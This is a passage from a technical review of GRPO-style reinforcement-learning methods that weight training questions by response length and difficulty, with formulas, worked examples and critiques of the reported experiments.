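ADORA with 2,000 questions beat GRPO with 10,000, which Ren and colleagues present as a sign of extreme sample efficiency. They also say that ADORA becomes increasingly effective as the data grows, but in their results the gap between ADORA and GRPO narrowed slightly. Geometry3K has only about 2,100 training questions, so the 10,000-question set must include other material or repeats, and the two sets may differ in the kind of data as well as the amount. The choice of questions can matter as much as the algorithm. In *NoisyRollout*, plain GRPO on 6,400 varied school mathematics questions reached 73.2% on MathVista, almost the score that Ren and colleagues reported for ADORA.

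### Which questions got the weight

Ren and colleagues tracked the 2,000 geometry questions through training. The rule worked best when it selected about half of them in each epoch (one pass through the data), and the number selected fell during training. Most unselected questions were easy, and harder ones were often selected again in later epochs. The paper describes this as an "easy to hard" strategy that returns to a question while it remains challenging.

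Part of that pattern would appear even if the weights had no effect. As the model improves, it solves more questions on all eight attempts, and those questions provide no training signal under either ADORA or plain GRPO. It would be more informative to count the down-weighted questions that had both right and wrong answers, because ADORA differs from GRPO only on those.

At the other extreme were more than 600 questions, about 30% of the training set, that the model never answered correctly. Reweighting can't make use of these questions unless some attempts succeed. To make that happen, Gao and colleagues add a few verified reasoning steps to hard questions as a hint. They also disguise easy questions to make them harder. In their ablation on 5,000 questions, removing these variants and the comparisons between them lowered average accuracy on three tests from 66.1% to 61.6%, while removing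 the difficulty weights lowered it only to 64.0%.

### Longer answers

Models trained with ADORA write longer answers than those trained with GRPO on every benchmark that Ren and colleagues plotted, and more of their answers are very long. Ren and colleagues call the increase in length moderate. The answers also contain more words such as "verify", "check" and "however", and far fewer uses of "step", which they associate with formulaic working. They conclude that the models monitor their own reasoning more.

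One example is a MathVista question in which the untrained model, the GRPO model and the ADORA model all at first misread the position of a diagonal. Only the ADORA model noticed and corrected the error, although it then kept reflecting longer than necessary. One example can't establish how often such corrections happen, and Kang and colleagues found that rechecking by reasoning models seldom changes the answer.

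To find out whether the extra length was useful, Ren and colleagues computed an overthinking score, where higher is worse. GRPO scored 31.5 on GSM8K and 44.8 on AIME24, while ADORA scored 32.2 and 40.1. They read this as a sign that ADORA reasons at length only when the problem requires it.

Ren and colleagues obtained the score by giving half of each model's outputs to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt written for agents, which are systems that act in an environment and observe the results. The prompt asked GPT-4o to judge whether the model relied on its own reasoning instead of interacting with the environment. A model scores high if it plans without acting, takes several actions without waiting for a response, or finishes without checking against the environment.

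A model solving a maths problem on its own has no environment to interact with, so every answer should score 8 or more on the prompt's 0-to-10 scale, the range for complete reliance on internal reasoning. The reported averages, presumably rescaled to 100, correspond to about 3 to 4.5, the range for models that interact regularly with their environment. GPT-4o must therefore have applied some other, unknown standard. Half the AIME24 outputs is also a sample of very few problems. Measuring accuracy at a fixed number of tokens would have answered the question directly.

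### Missing controls

The experiments compare ADORA only with no weighting, so they can't show that any gain comes from its choice of questions. Any uneven set of weights makes training depend on fewer questions. If half the questions pass the vision rule's test and all are otherwise alike, a batch of 128 questions is about as noisy as an unweighted batch of 77. This extra noise could affect the results by itself. A simple control would compute ADORA's weights as usual, then shuffle them among the questions with both right and wrong answers. This would keep the spread of the weights but remove their connection to length and difficulty.

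The experiments also lack a control with a plain length bonus, a small extra reward for longer correct answers. Tuning the bonus to produce answers as long as ADORA's would show whether selecting questions helps beyond making answers longer. The baseline also needs tuning, starting with its learning rate, because the outside GRPO runs did better than the paper's own on MathVerse.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly mathematics and geometry, that the rule may need redesigning for other subjects, and that its use beyond GRPO needs more study.

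## GRPO-LEAD, which favours short correct answers and hard questions

ADORA trains harder on a question when a correct answer to it is long. *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025), which appeared a month after ADORA's first post, gives slightly more reward to the shorter of two correct answers. It combines three changes to GRPO: a reward that falls as a correct answer gets longer, a penalty for wrong answers, and a weight on the advantages that depends on the question's success rate.

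### The reward and the weight

A correct answer's reward depends on its length relative to the other correct answers in its group:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha z_i} & \text{if correct}\\ -1 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases} \qquad z_i = \frac{|o_i| - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths. A correct answer of average length earns 1, and one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.905.

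GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual. The last step multiplies each advantage by a value of a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from a high level to a low one as its input rises:

$$w(x) = A + \frac{B-A}{1+e^{k(x-\rho_0)}}, \qquad A=0.4,\quad B=1.5,\quad \rho_0=0.75,\quad k=10.$$

Positive advantages get the weight $w(p)$ and negative ones get $w(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. In the example group, with a success rate of 0.375, the steps give:

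| | Reward | Advantage | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | 1.05 | +1.338 | 1.47 | +1.973 |
| Correct, 420 tokens | 1.02 | +1.313 | 1.47 | +1.937 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | 0.93 | +1.220 | 1.47 | +1.799 |
| Each wrong response | −1 | −0.774 | 1.26 | −0.972 |

The 300-token answer gets only 10% more weight than the 900-token one. Sequence averaging already reinforces each token of the shorter answer three times as strongly, so in a mixed group the new length preference adds little to the existing one.

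The preference for short answers is much stronger when every answer is correct. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns small differences in reward into large differences in advantage, as it does with a simple length penalty. If the three correct answers formed their own group, the success rate would be 1, so the logistic curve would give the two positive advantages a weight of 0.48 and the negative one a weight of 1.50. The weighted advantages would be +0.45, +0.22 and −2.08. On questions the model always solves, GRPO-LEAD therefore mainly discourages long correct answers.

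Standardising the lengths also removes their scale. Correct answers of 5,000, 5,012 and 5,060 tokens would earn the same three rewards as those of 300, 420 and 900, although saving 60 tokens in 5,000 hardly matters.

The released code limits the damage with a rule that is missing from the formula. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-implemented GRPO-LEAD from that code in *PAPO* and describe a "length gate", which gives every correct answer a reward of 1 if the three shortest correct answers in the group average less than 4,096 tokens. Length therefore affects the reward only on questions where even the shortest correct answers are long. The correct answers in the example group average 540 tokens, so the code would ignore their lengths.

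### Does the weight favour hard questions?

Zhang and Zuo intended the logistic weight to strengthen the signal from challenging problems. For correct answers it does. The next table leaves out the length term and shows groups of eight with different numbers of successes:

| Correct out of 8 | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
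| 1 | 1.50 | 0.645 | +3.96 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 1.26 | +1.90 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.42 | +1.42 | −1.42 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.47 | +0.97 | −1.90 |
| 7 | 0.645 | 1.50 | +0.24 | −3.96 |

Under GRPO-LEAD, a success on the question with one correct answer in eight counts 16 times as much as a success on the question with seven in eight, compared with 7 times under plain GRPO. GRPO-LEAD penalises mistakes heavily on easy questions and hardly at all on hard ones.

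GRPO-LEAD's two weights leave advantages that no longer sum to zero, whereas a single weight per question would keep the sum at zero. The advantages sum to +2.26 when one of eight responses is correct and to −2.26 when seven are. If all eight responses opened with the same sentence, training would therefore make that sentence more likely on the hard question and less likely on the easy one.

The two weights also largely cancel the preference for hard questions. When every token counts equally and groups are large, the average update for a question still points along the gradient of its success rate. The weights multiply its size by

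$$(1-p)\,w(p) + p\,w(1-p).$$

This expression is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. A question the model solves 5% of the time and one it solves 95% of the time both get a factor of 1.45, and the factor stays between 1.36 and 1.50 across all success rates. AdamW cancels any scaling common to all questions, so only this small variation between them remains.

The rarer outcome supplies most of the average signal. When the model usually fails a question, a typical failure mostly reflects what the model already does, and the updates from many such failures nearly cancel. The rare success on such a question has a weight of about 1.5, as does the rare failure on a question the model usually solves.

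So GRPO-LEAD emphasises unusual outcomes more than hard questions. Applying $w(p)$ to both positive and negative advantages would be a simpler way to shift training towards hard questions. A question with one success in eight would then have 2.3 times the multiplier of a question with seven. The calculation leaves out sequence averaging, clipping and the noise of small groups, any of which could make the actual rule behave differently.

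### Guessing under a token limit

Giving wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of the usual 0 has no effect on its own. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that adding the same number to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Rewards of 1 and −1 therefore give the same advantages as 1 and 0. In the example group, the wrong answers' advantage is −0.774 with the penalty and −0.775 under plain GRPO, and the difference comes from the length term.

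The penalty matters when some responses receive a third reward value. In the scheme that Zhang and Zuo illustrate, an answer that is cut off at the token limit gets 0, while a finished wrong answer gets −1.

GRPO-LEAD penalises wrong answers because a model rewarded only for correct ones learns to guess. If the model is close to the token limit and has not solved the problem, a wrong answer earns the same zero reward as running out of tokens, so any guess that might be right is worth making. Training under a limit then teaches the model to stop early and commit to an answer, which shortens responses without making the reasoning more efficient.

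*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats correct, wrong and unfinished responses separately. The chance of a correct completion is the chance of finishing multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers. Guessing raises the chance of finishing and lowers the accuracy, but the product can still go up. *PAEC* (2026) illustrates how a length limit affects training even without a length penalty. With a cap of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of the responses were cut off at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted.

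With the penalty, a guess that has a chance $c$ of being right earns on average

$$c \times 1 + (1-c)\times(-1) = 2c - 1.$$

A guess has a higher expected reward than the 0 for an unfinished answer only if its chance of being correct, $c$, is above 50%. More generally, with a penalty of $\lambda$, the break-even point is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a penalty of 0.25 would reward guessing whenever the chance is above 20%. The length term hardly changes the break-even point. With a penalty of 1, it rises only to 52% for a correct answer that earns 0.93 because it is long.

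#### Does training respect the break-even point?

GRPO compares responses within a group instead of maximising this average directly, so the threshold could in principle be elsewhere. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a closely related case, in which a model chooses between a guaranteed reward and an attempt that is rewarded only if a checker accepts it. Their simplest prediction is that the model will keep making attempts if their expected reward is larger than the guaranteed one. They tested this in seven settings, including one where a model could answer school maths problems or reply "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended with the model giving up on attempts. The model also kept making attempts in some runs slightly below the threshold, because training raised the success rate before the attempts disappeared.

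GRPO-LEAD's rewards are +1 for a right answer, 0 for an unfinished one and −1 for a wrong one. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 1 and 0, and the same prediction then gives a threshold of 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide by the standard deviation, and they note that doing so moves the threshold. With GRPO-LEAD's rewards, however, it stays at 50%, because when half of the finished answers are right, the rewards are symmetric around 0 and neither finished nor unfinished answers have an advantage on average.

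GRPO-LEAD's logistic weight lowers the chance of being right that a finished answer needs for training to reinforce it on average. In a group with one finished answer and seven unfinished ones, a correct finished answer has an advantage of +2.65, which the weight of 1.50 raises to +3.96. If the finished answer is wrong, the success rate is zero, and the weight of 0.48 on negative advantages shrinks its advantage from −2.65 to −1.28. On average, training then reinforces the finished answer if its chance of being right is above 24%, rather than 50% without the weight. The logistic weight thus undermines the penalty for wrong answers on the hardest questions, where a model is most likely to run short of tokens and guess.

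The best evidence that a third reward can reduce guessing comes from factual questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two schemes under GRPO. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including an admission of uncertainty, while the other gave 0 for that admission. Under the first scheme, the model almost stopped admitting uncertainty, since doing so earned the same −1 as a false answer. On CRAG, a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents answered 39.5% of questions wrongly under the first scheme and 19.4% under the second. Correct answers fell less, from 60.3% to 56.6%.

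Running out of tokens, though, doesn't express uncertainty or help the reader. The penalty also creates a new incentive to ramble until the token limit when an answer is more likely to be wrong than right, because answering then has a lower expected reward. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain too much early in training and never recover. Once every response in a group abstains, all the rewards are 0, so that group provides no training signal to correct the behaviour.

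A designer can remove this incentive by instead penalising answers that exceed the length limit more than wrong ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by giving over-limit answers −1, which encourages guessing again. Which failure to penalise more depends on the use. In most applications a confident wrong answer is worse than none, but guessing is the right policy in a competition that deducts no marks for errors.

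### The ablation and the 14B model

Zhang and Zuo tested the changes on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They added the parts one after another and measured average accuracy and response length on AIME24 and AIME25. Rounded, the results were:

| | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
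| Before reinforcement learning | 43% | 7,000 | 29% | 7,100 |
| GRPO with the length reward | 44% | 5,300 | 31% | 5,200 |
| Logistic weight added | 46% | 5,300 | 33% | 5,400 |
| Penalty for wrong answers added | 47% | 6,100 | 35% | 6,300 |

With the length reward, the model used about a quarter fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. The logistic weight raised both scores by about two points at nearly the same length. The penalty added another point or two but reversed roughly half of the token savings.

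The table does not include plain GRPO because Zhang and Zuo lost the checkpoint from that run. This is a serious gap, because plain GRPO under the same token limit would probably have raised accuracy and might also have shortened the answers, since unfinished ones get no reward. The first step therefore measures the combined effect of reinforcement learning and the length reward. The later steps are better comparisons, but differences of one or two points are weak evidence on tests this small.

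The token limit also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. The tests allowed roughly 8,000 tokens, and the starting model used about 7,000 on average, so many of its answers must have been cut off. DeepSeek had reported 55.5% on AIME 2024 for the same model with a limit of 32,768. A model that learns to finish in time can score higher at 8,000 tokens without solving any problem it couldn't already solve with a longer limit. That is still an improvement for someone who has to work within 8,000 tokens.

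Less guessing could explain why answers got longer after the penalty was added, but the penalty also weakens the length reward directly. It doubles the gap in reward between right and wrong answers, which raises the standard deviation. Dividing by this larger standard deviation shrinks the advantage of short correct answers over long ones. In the example group, before the logistic weight is applied, the advantage of the 300-token answer over the 900-token one is 0.24 if wrong answers earn 0 and 0.12 if they earn −1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 along with the penalty would have kept the length preference about the same in groups with both right and wrong answers, and would have shown how much of the extra length came from less guessing.

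Zhang and Zuo did not search for the best constants, so the values of $\alpha$, $A$, $B$, $\rho_0$ and $k$ are reasonable guesses. The method might do better with other values, and the ablation can't show whether any particular constant matters.

Zhang and Zuo also trained a 14B version, which they describe as state of the art for its size at the time. Training raised the model's score from 61% to 65% on AIME24 and from 43% to 54% on AIME25, while shortening its answers by about 10% and 14% respectively. Light-R1-14B-DS, trained from the same starting model, scored 64% and 51%, with longer answers than both the starting model and Zhang and Zuo's version.

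These results are good for the whole recipe but give little evidence about the three changes. The 14B model also had supervised fine-tuning on a curated set of problems before reinforcement learning, and Zhang and Zuo credit model scale and data quality for part of the improvement. Light-R1 also used different data, so comparing the two models does not isolate the algorithm's effect.

The outside re-implementation by Tan and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. They gained 5.9 points on OlympiadBench by adding a score for reasoning quality to GRPO-LEAD, which shows that the method left room for improvement. But they used Qwen2.5-7B-Base, whose correct answers to MATH500 problems averaged only about 800 tokens before training. The length reward had a gate at 4,096 tokens, so it was probably switched off for most questions.

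### Why GRPO-LEAD and ADORA treat length differently

Both methods multiply GRPO's advantages to improve reasoning on hard problems, but they start with models at very different stages of training. Ren and colleagues mostly trained base and instruction-tuned models that had never imitated long solutions. For such a model, a long correct answer may be one of the first signs of deliberate reasoning. Zhang and Zuo's 7B model was already writing 7,000 tokens per answer and was unlikely to need more deliberation, so their problem was fitting its reasoning into a token budget.

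The rules also act at different levels, since ADORA changes how much a whole question counts and GRPO-LEAD's length reward changes the preference among that question's correct answers. A designer could therefore use both. In the example, ADORA would double the group's weight, and GRPO-LEAD would slightly favour the 300-token answer within it.

In a control experiment on a base model with short answers, Tan and colleagues directly rewarded length by giving longer correct answers a higher advantage than shorter correct ones, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 47.0%, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO, but fell to 40.5% by the end of training, compared with 43.0% for plain GRPO. The experiment doesn't test ADORA, whose question weight encourages length far less directly, but it suggests that a fixed preference for longer reasoning can stop helping later in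 training, even where longer reasoning helps at first.

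## Weighting questions by difficulty alone

GRPO-LEAD uses both response length and question difficulty. Several methods from 2026 leave length out and weight a question mainly by how often the model solves it. Some give more weight to hard questions, one gives more to questions of medium difficulty, and another shifts weight from easy questions to hard ones as the model improves.

### Raising the weight of hard questions

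*Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that hard but solvable questions make the best training material. If a model solves a question once in eight attempts, it has only partly learned the skill involved, and it can learn from the one success. Hard questions may also be combinations of easier ones, so practice on them could carry over to other questions. The paper starts from a proof that GRPO gives hard questions less total weight than questions the model solves about half the time.

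Their algorithm, Difficulty-Aware Group Policy Optimization (DGPO), changes this in two steps. The first divides by the rewards' mean absolute deviation, their average distance from the group's mean, instead of the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 this equals $2p(1-p)$, so the advantages become

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{2p}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{1}{2(1-p)},$$

and their sizes add up to $G$ in every mixed group. With one success in eight, the correct response gets +4.00 instead of +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.57 instead of −0.38.

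With large groups, the new normaliser replaces GRPO's arcsine objective with the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising the success rate on a question from 1% to 2% then counts about 18 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, compared with four times under GRPO. But raising it from 98% to 99% also counts about 18 times as much, so this step favours very easy questions as much as very hard ones.

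The second step adds the preference for hard questions. It multiplies the advantages for question $s$ by

$$\lambda_s = B\,\frac{e^{-p_s/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{-p_j/T}}, \qquad T = 2,$$

where $B$ is the number of mixed groups in the batch. In groups of eight, a question with one success gets 1.45 times the multiplier of a question with seven. After both steps, the hard question has 121% of the total weight of an evenly split one, and the easy question has 83%.

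Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.61% |
| Loss averaged over mixed groups only | 37.71% |
| Balanced normaliser added | 38.65% |
| Hard-question weight added, $T=10$ | 39.27% |
| Hard-question weight added, $T=5$ | 39.53% |
| Hard-question weight added, $T=2$ | 39.79% |
| Hard-question weight added, $T=1$ | 39.03% |

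At $T=10$, no question's weight can exceed another's by more than 11%, yet accuracy rose by 0.62 points, over half of the gain at $T=2$. Such a small change in the weights is unlikely to have had that much effect, so part of the gain probably comes from variation between training runs. The balanced normaliser's gain of 0.94 points may also come partly from this variation.

The combination has better support. DGPO beat GRPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points on three other text models and by 2.5 points on geometry questions with diagrams. It also helped when Dai and colleagues added it to three other GRPO variants, DAPO, GSPO and GPG. In the main experiment, adding only GRPO-LEAD's logistic weight to GRPO gave a score of 38.26%, between those of plain GRPO and DGPO.

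Changing the questions worked at least as well as reweighting them. Dai and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite the MATH questions by adding a background story, an invented mathematical term or an extra sub-problem, while keeping the original answer. After the same amount of training, DGPO scored 39.90% with only the original questions in the training set, 40.73% with simple rephrasings added and 42.17% with the harder versions added.

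### What small groups get wrong about hard questions

A second argument for weighting hard questions is statistical. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that a group's observed success rate, $\hat p$, is a poor estimate of the true rate $p$ once training ignores the groups without a signal. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the group has eight responses. All eight fail 43% of the time, and those groups drop out. Among the mixed groups that remain, the expected success rate is

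$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p-p^8}{1-(1-p)^8-p^8} \approx \frac{0.1}{0.5695} = 0.176.$$

The groups that train the model therefore make the question look easier than it is. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean, a correct response should get $1-0.1=0.9$ but gets only 0.79 on average. On easy questions, these groups make the question look harder than it is, and the rare wrong answer gets too small a penalty.

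The 0.79 is 7/8 of 0.9, and the factor of 7/8 comes from including each response in its own baseline. This factor is the same for every question, so AdamW cancels it, and the reduction is less serious than it looks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias exists only among mixed groups and disappears once groups without a signal are counted.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does reduce the advantage of correct responses to hard questions in particular. For a question with a true success rate of 0.1, a correct response would get an advantage of $0.9/0.3 = 3.00$ if the advantage were calculated from the true rate. When it is calculated from groups of eight, the average is 2.09, which is 30% lower. For a question with a true rate of 0.5, the shortfall is only about 7%. This is the same effect that keeps hard questions from getting the extra weight the arcsine formula predicts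 when groups are small, and it gives some justification for a correction.

Applying one is harder because only the eight results are known during training, not the true success rate. Yang and colleagues selected 50 questions from each of two training sets, choosing questions that Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly once in eight attempts, then sampled 128 responses to each question. Only 24 questions from one set and 15 from the other had fewer than 16 correct responses. The rest had a success rate of at least one in eight, so their single correct responses had received about the right credit or too much. When a training set has few very hard questions, most of the questions answered correctly once in eight attempts are easier ones on which the model was unlucky.

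#### A correction based on training history

The remedy from Yang and colleagues, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), compares each group with the model's recent record. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the average success rate over past batches and multiplies each advantage by

$$w_i = \lambda\, e^{\pm|\hat p - C|}.$$

The sign is positive for correct responses to questions harder than $C$ and for wrong responses to questions easier than $C$. It is negative for all other responses. If $C$ is 0.5 and one response in eight is correct, HA-DW multiplies the advantage of the correct response by 1.45 and that of each wrong response by 0.69, ignoring $\lambda$. If seven of the eight are correct, the wrong response gets 1.45 and each correct response gets 0.69. So at $C=0.5$ HA-DW strengthens rare outcomes on both hard and easy questions, as GRPO-LEAD's logistic weights do. It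 favours hard questions only once the model succeeds more than half the time.

On five mathematics tests, adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average score from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7% to 27.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues compared five runs of each method on the 4B model, and HA-DW scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher on every test, with p-values below 0.01. This evidence is stronger than that for most other weighting rules, which were tested with one training run per setting.

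The history contributes less than the name suggests. Replacing $C$ with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8% to 48.1%.

The results for $\lambda$ are puzzling because $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage by the same number, which should have almost no effect with AdamW and no KL penalty. Yet the average rose from 46.5% at $\lambda=0.5$, no better than plain GRPO, to 48.7% at 1.3, then fell to 47.3% at 2. The runs also capped the size of each gradient, which could make the scale matter. If the cap is not the explanation, the differences are noise as large as HA-DW's whole benefit. That much noise would be hard to reconcile with how closely the five repeated runs agreed.

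Neither DGPO nor HA-DW uses response length in its weighting, but both changed it. Compared with GRPO, DGPO produced shorter responses on MATH500 and HA-DW produced longer ones, so favouring hard questions evidently has no fixed effect on length. The extra length explains at most part of HA-DW's gain, because HA-DW still scored 48.0% against GRPO's 46.5% with the same total number of generated tokens.

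### Doubling the credit for rare successes

DAPO uses dynamic sampling to replace groups that provide no signal. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that this weakens learning from hard questions. When the true success rate is 0.1 and each group has eight responses, discarding those groups multiplies the average penalty on a wrong response by 1.92 but leaves the average credit for a correct one unchanged. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the mistakes it has sampled instead of learning from its rare successes.

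The 1.92 figure is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The average penalty rises only because it no longer includes the wrong responses in the discarded groups, which had zero advantage. Within each remaining group, the advantages of the correct and wrong responses still balance. Discarding groups doesn't change the relative weight of questions either, because a hard question is less likely to be kept, and this exactly offsets its larger average update when it is.

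Their method, DA3PO, doubles the advantage of every correct response in groups with a success rate below 0.5. This is far more than is needed to correct the imbalance they calculate. For the groups of 16 used in their experiments, their formula gives a factor of 1.26 at a success rate of 10% and almost exactly 1 at 30%. The doubling is better understood as a deliberate preference for successes on hard questions.

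DA3PO outperformed DAPO in Gan and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 39.6% with DA3PO and 34.6% with DAPO, while Qwen3-8B-Base scored 46.9% with DA3PO and 41.5% with DAPO. The share of problems solved at least once in several attempts also rose by about six points for each model. One of the seven tests, AIME24, was also the validation set, but the average gain on the other six was just as large. However, Gan and colleagues compared values of the multiplier on the same tests, and a five-point gain from a one-line change to the weighting needs to be confirmed with repeated training runs before anyone relies on it.

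Dynamic sampling also requires extra samples, however the questions are weighted. In the 6,000-question simulation from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, replacing the groups without a learning signal gave the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as many samples. The share of such groups rose towards one during training, as the model mastered more questions.

### Protecting rare solutions

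Another reason to give easy questions less weight is unrelated to hard ones. RLVR often raises accuracy on the first attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this decline to correct solutions that are missing from the group. When the only correct solution in a mixed group is the usual one, training reinforces it and can make a rarer correct solution less likely.

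Let $\mu$ be the chance that a response is correct and $\tau$ the chance that it uses a particular rare correct solution. A group of $N$ responses is mixed but misses that solution with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

For a question that the model solves half the time, with 5% of all responses using the rare method, this probability is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. It is among the highest for groups of eight, a common choice, because very small groups often provide no signal and large ones usually include the rare method.

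GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B followed this pattern. The share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. F-GRPO uses groups of eight and multiplies all of a question's advantages by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of successful responses in the group and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. This reduces the advantages to 94% of their ordinary size for a question with one success in eight, and to 35% for a question with seven.

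F-GRPO raised the 256-attempt score on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% and first-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%. The average 256-attempt score on mathematics rose in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms. But ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate reached 69.2%, so lowering the learning rate alone gives about five of the six points. F-GRPO helped more outside mathematics, where it scored 63.3%, compared with 57.9% for the lower learning rate and 55.9% for ordinary GRPO. The untrained model could already solve 70.5% of the mathematics problems within 256 attempts, so F-GRPO mostly preserved abilities that the model was losing under ordinary GRPO.

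### The case for medium questions

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, recommend concentrating on questions that the model solves about half the time. Further training on easy questions, they argue, mostly makes the model more confident in answers it already gets right. On the hardest ones, learning has to wait until a correct response turns up. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies a question's advantages by

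$$v = c\left(1-4\left(d-\tfrac12\right)^2\right) = 4c\,p(1-p),$$

where $d=1-p$ is the group's error rate and $c$ is a measure of confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens.

A calculation that is not in the paper supports the choice of $4p(1-p)$. If every response contributes a gradient of similar size and the responses' random errors are independent, a question's total weight indicates the strength of its signal, and the sum of its squared advantages indicates the variance of its noise. Under GRPO, the ratio of squared signal to noise variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the ratio for a question with one success in eight is 44% of the ratio for an evenly split question. Weighting a question can't improve its ratio, because the weight scales signal and noise together, but it can reduce the influence of noisy questions on the batch, as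 CoDaPO's weight does.

Zhou and colleagues tested four difficulty weights, each with four ways of using confidence, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The scores are averages over MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25, where plain GRPO scored 30.4%:

| Questions favoured | With $c$ as the confidence factor | Average over four confidence factors |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| Easy | 31.7% | 31.3% |
| Both extremes | 30.2% | 29.9% |
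| Medium | 32.0% | 31.5% |

The medium weight scored only slightly higher than the easy one. Elsewhere the paper reports 31.5% instead of 32.0% for what appears to be the same medium setting, and that difference is larger than the medium weight's lead. The poor result for hard questions is more convincing, because the hard weight scored below the other two with all four confidence factors.

This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues, who improved the same model with a rule that favours hard questions. But Zhou and colleagues' hard weight reduces the influence of easy questions far more. It multiplies the advantages by the error rate, so a question with seven successes in eight gets only 17% of the total weight of an evenly split one, compared with 83% under DGPO. Zhou and colleagues also used batches of 16 questions, and one noisy group has much more influence in a batch that small. Their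 result is therefore more a warning about steep weights in small batches than a refutation of DGPO.

Training GRPO only on the MATH questions labelled Level 5, the hardest category, did worse still, averaging 38.0% over seven tests, compared with 39.1% for GRPO on the full MATH training set. The full CoDaPO method scored 41.3%, but it uses half of its sampling budget for new responses to the four highest-valued questions in each batch. In the three-test comparison, the weight added 1.1 points and this resampling added another 1.3.

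### Moving from easy to hard

If favouring hard questions and favouring easy ones are each right at some stage of training, a fixed weight will be wrong for part of the run. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with two rules. The hard rule divides GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt p$, which gives hard questions more weight, and the easy rule divides them by $\sqrt{1-p}$, which gives easy questions more weight. The hard rule did best on AIME 2025, while the easy rule was slightly ahead on first attempts at the easier MATH and AMC23 problems. On the training questions, the easy rule produced correct responses fastest at first, but the hard rule did better later.

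Their method, A-GRAE, mixes the two rules according to the average reward in the current batch, $\omega$:

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{2}\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt p}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt{1-p}}\right).$$

As the model improves, $\omega$ rises and weight moves from easy questions to hard ones. The next table compares the resulting total weights in groups of eight with those from the other question weights, as percentages of the total weight at an even split. It leaves out CoDaPO's confidence factor.

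| | 1 of 8 correct | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66% | 87% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| DGPO | 121% | 113% | 100% | 88% | 83% |
| F-GRPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 88% | 106% | 100% | 61% | 33% |
| CoDaPO | 29% | 65% | 100% | 65% | 29% |
| A-GRAE at $\omega=0.2$ | 66% | 81% | 100% | 112% | 116% |
| A-GRAE at $\omega=0.8$ | 116% | 112% | 100% | 81% | 66% |

A-GRAE's weights late in training resemble DGPO's. In the main experiment, they may have been similar from the start. The untrained model already solved 63% of MATH test problems, so $\omega$ was probably above one half almost from the beginning, and the easy phase would have been short or absent.

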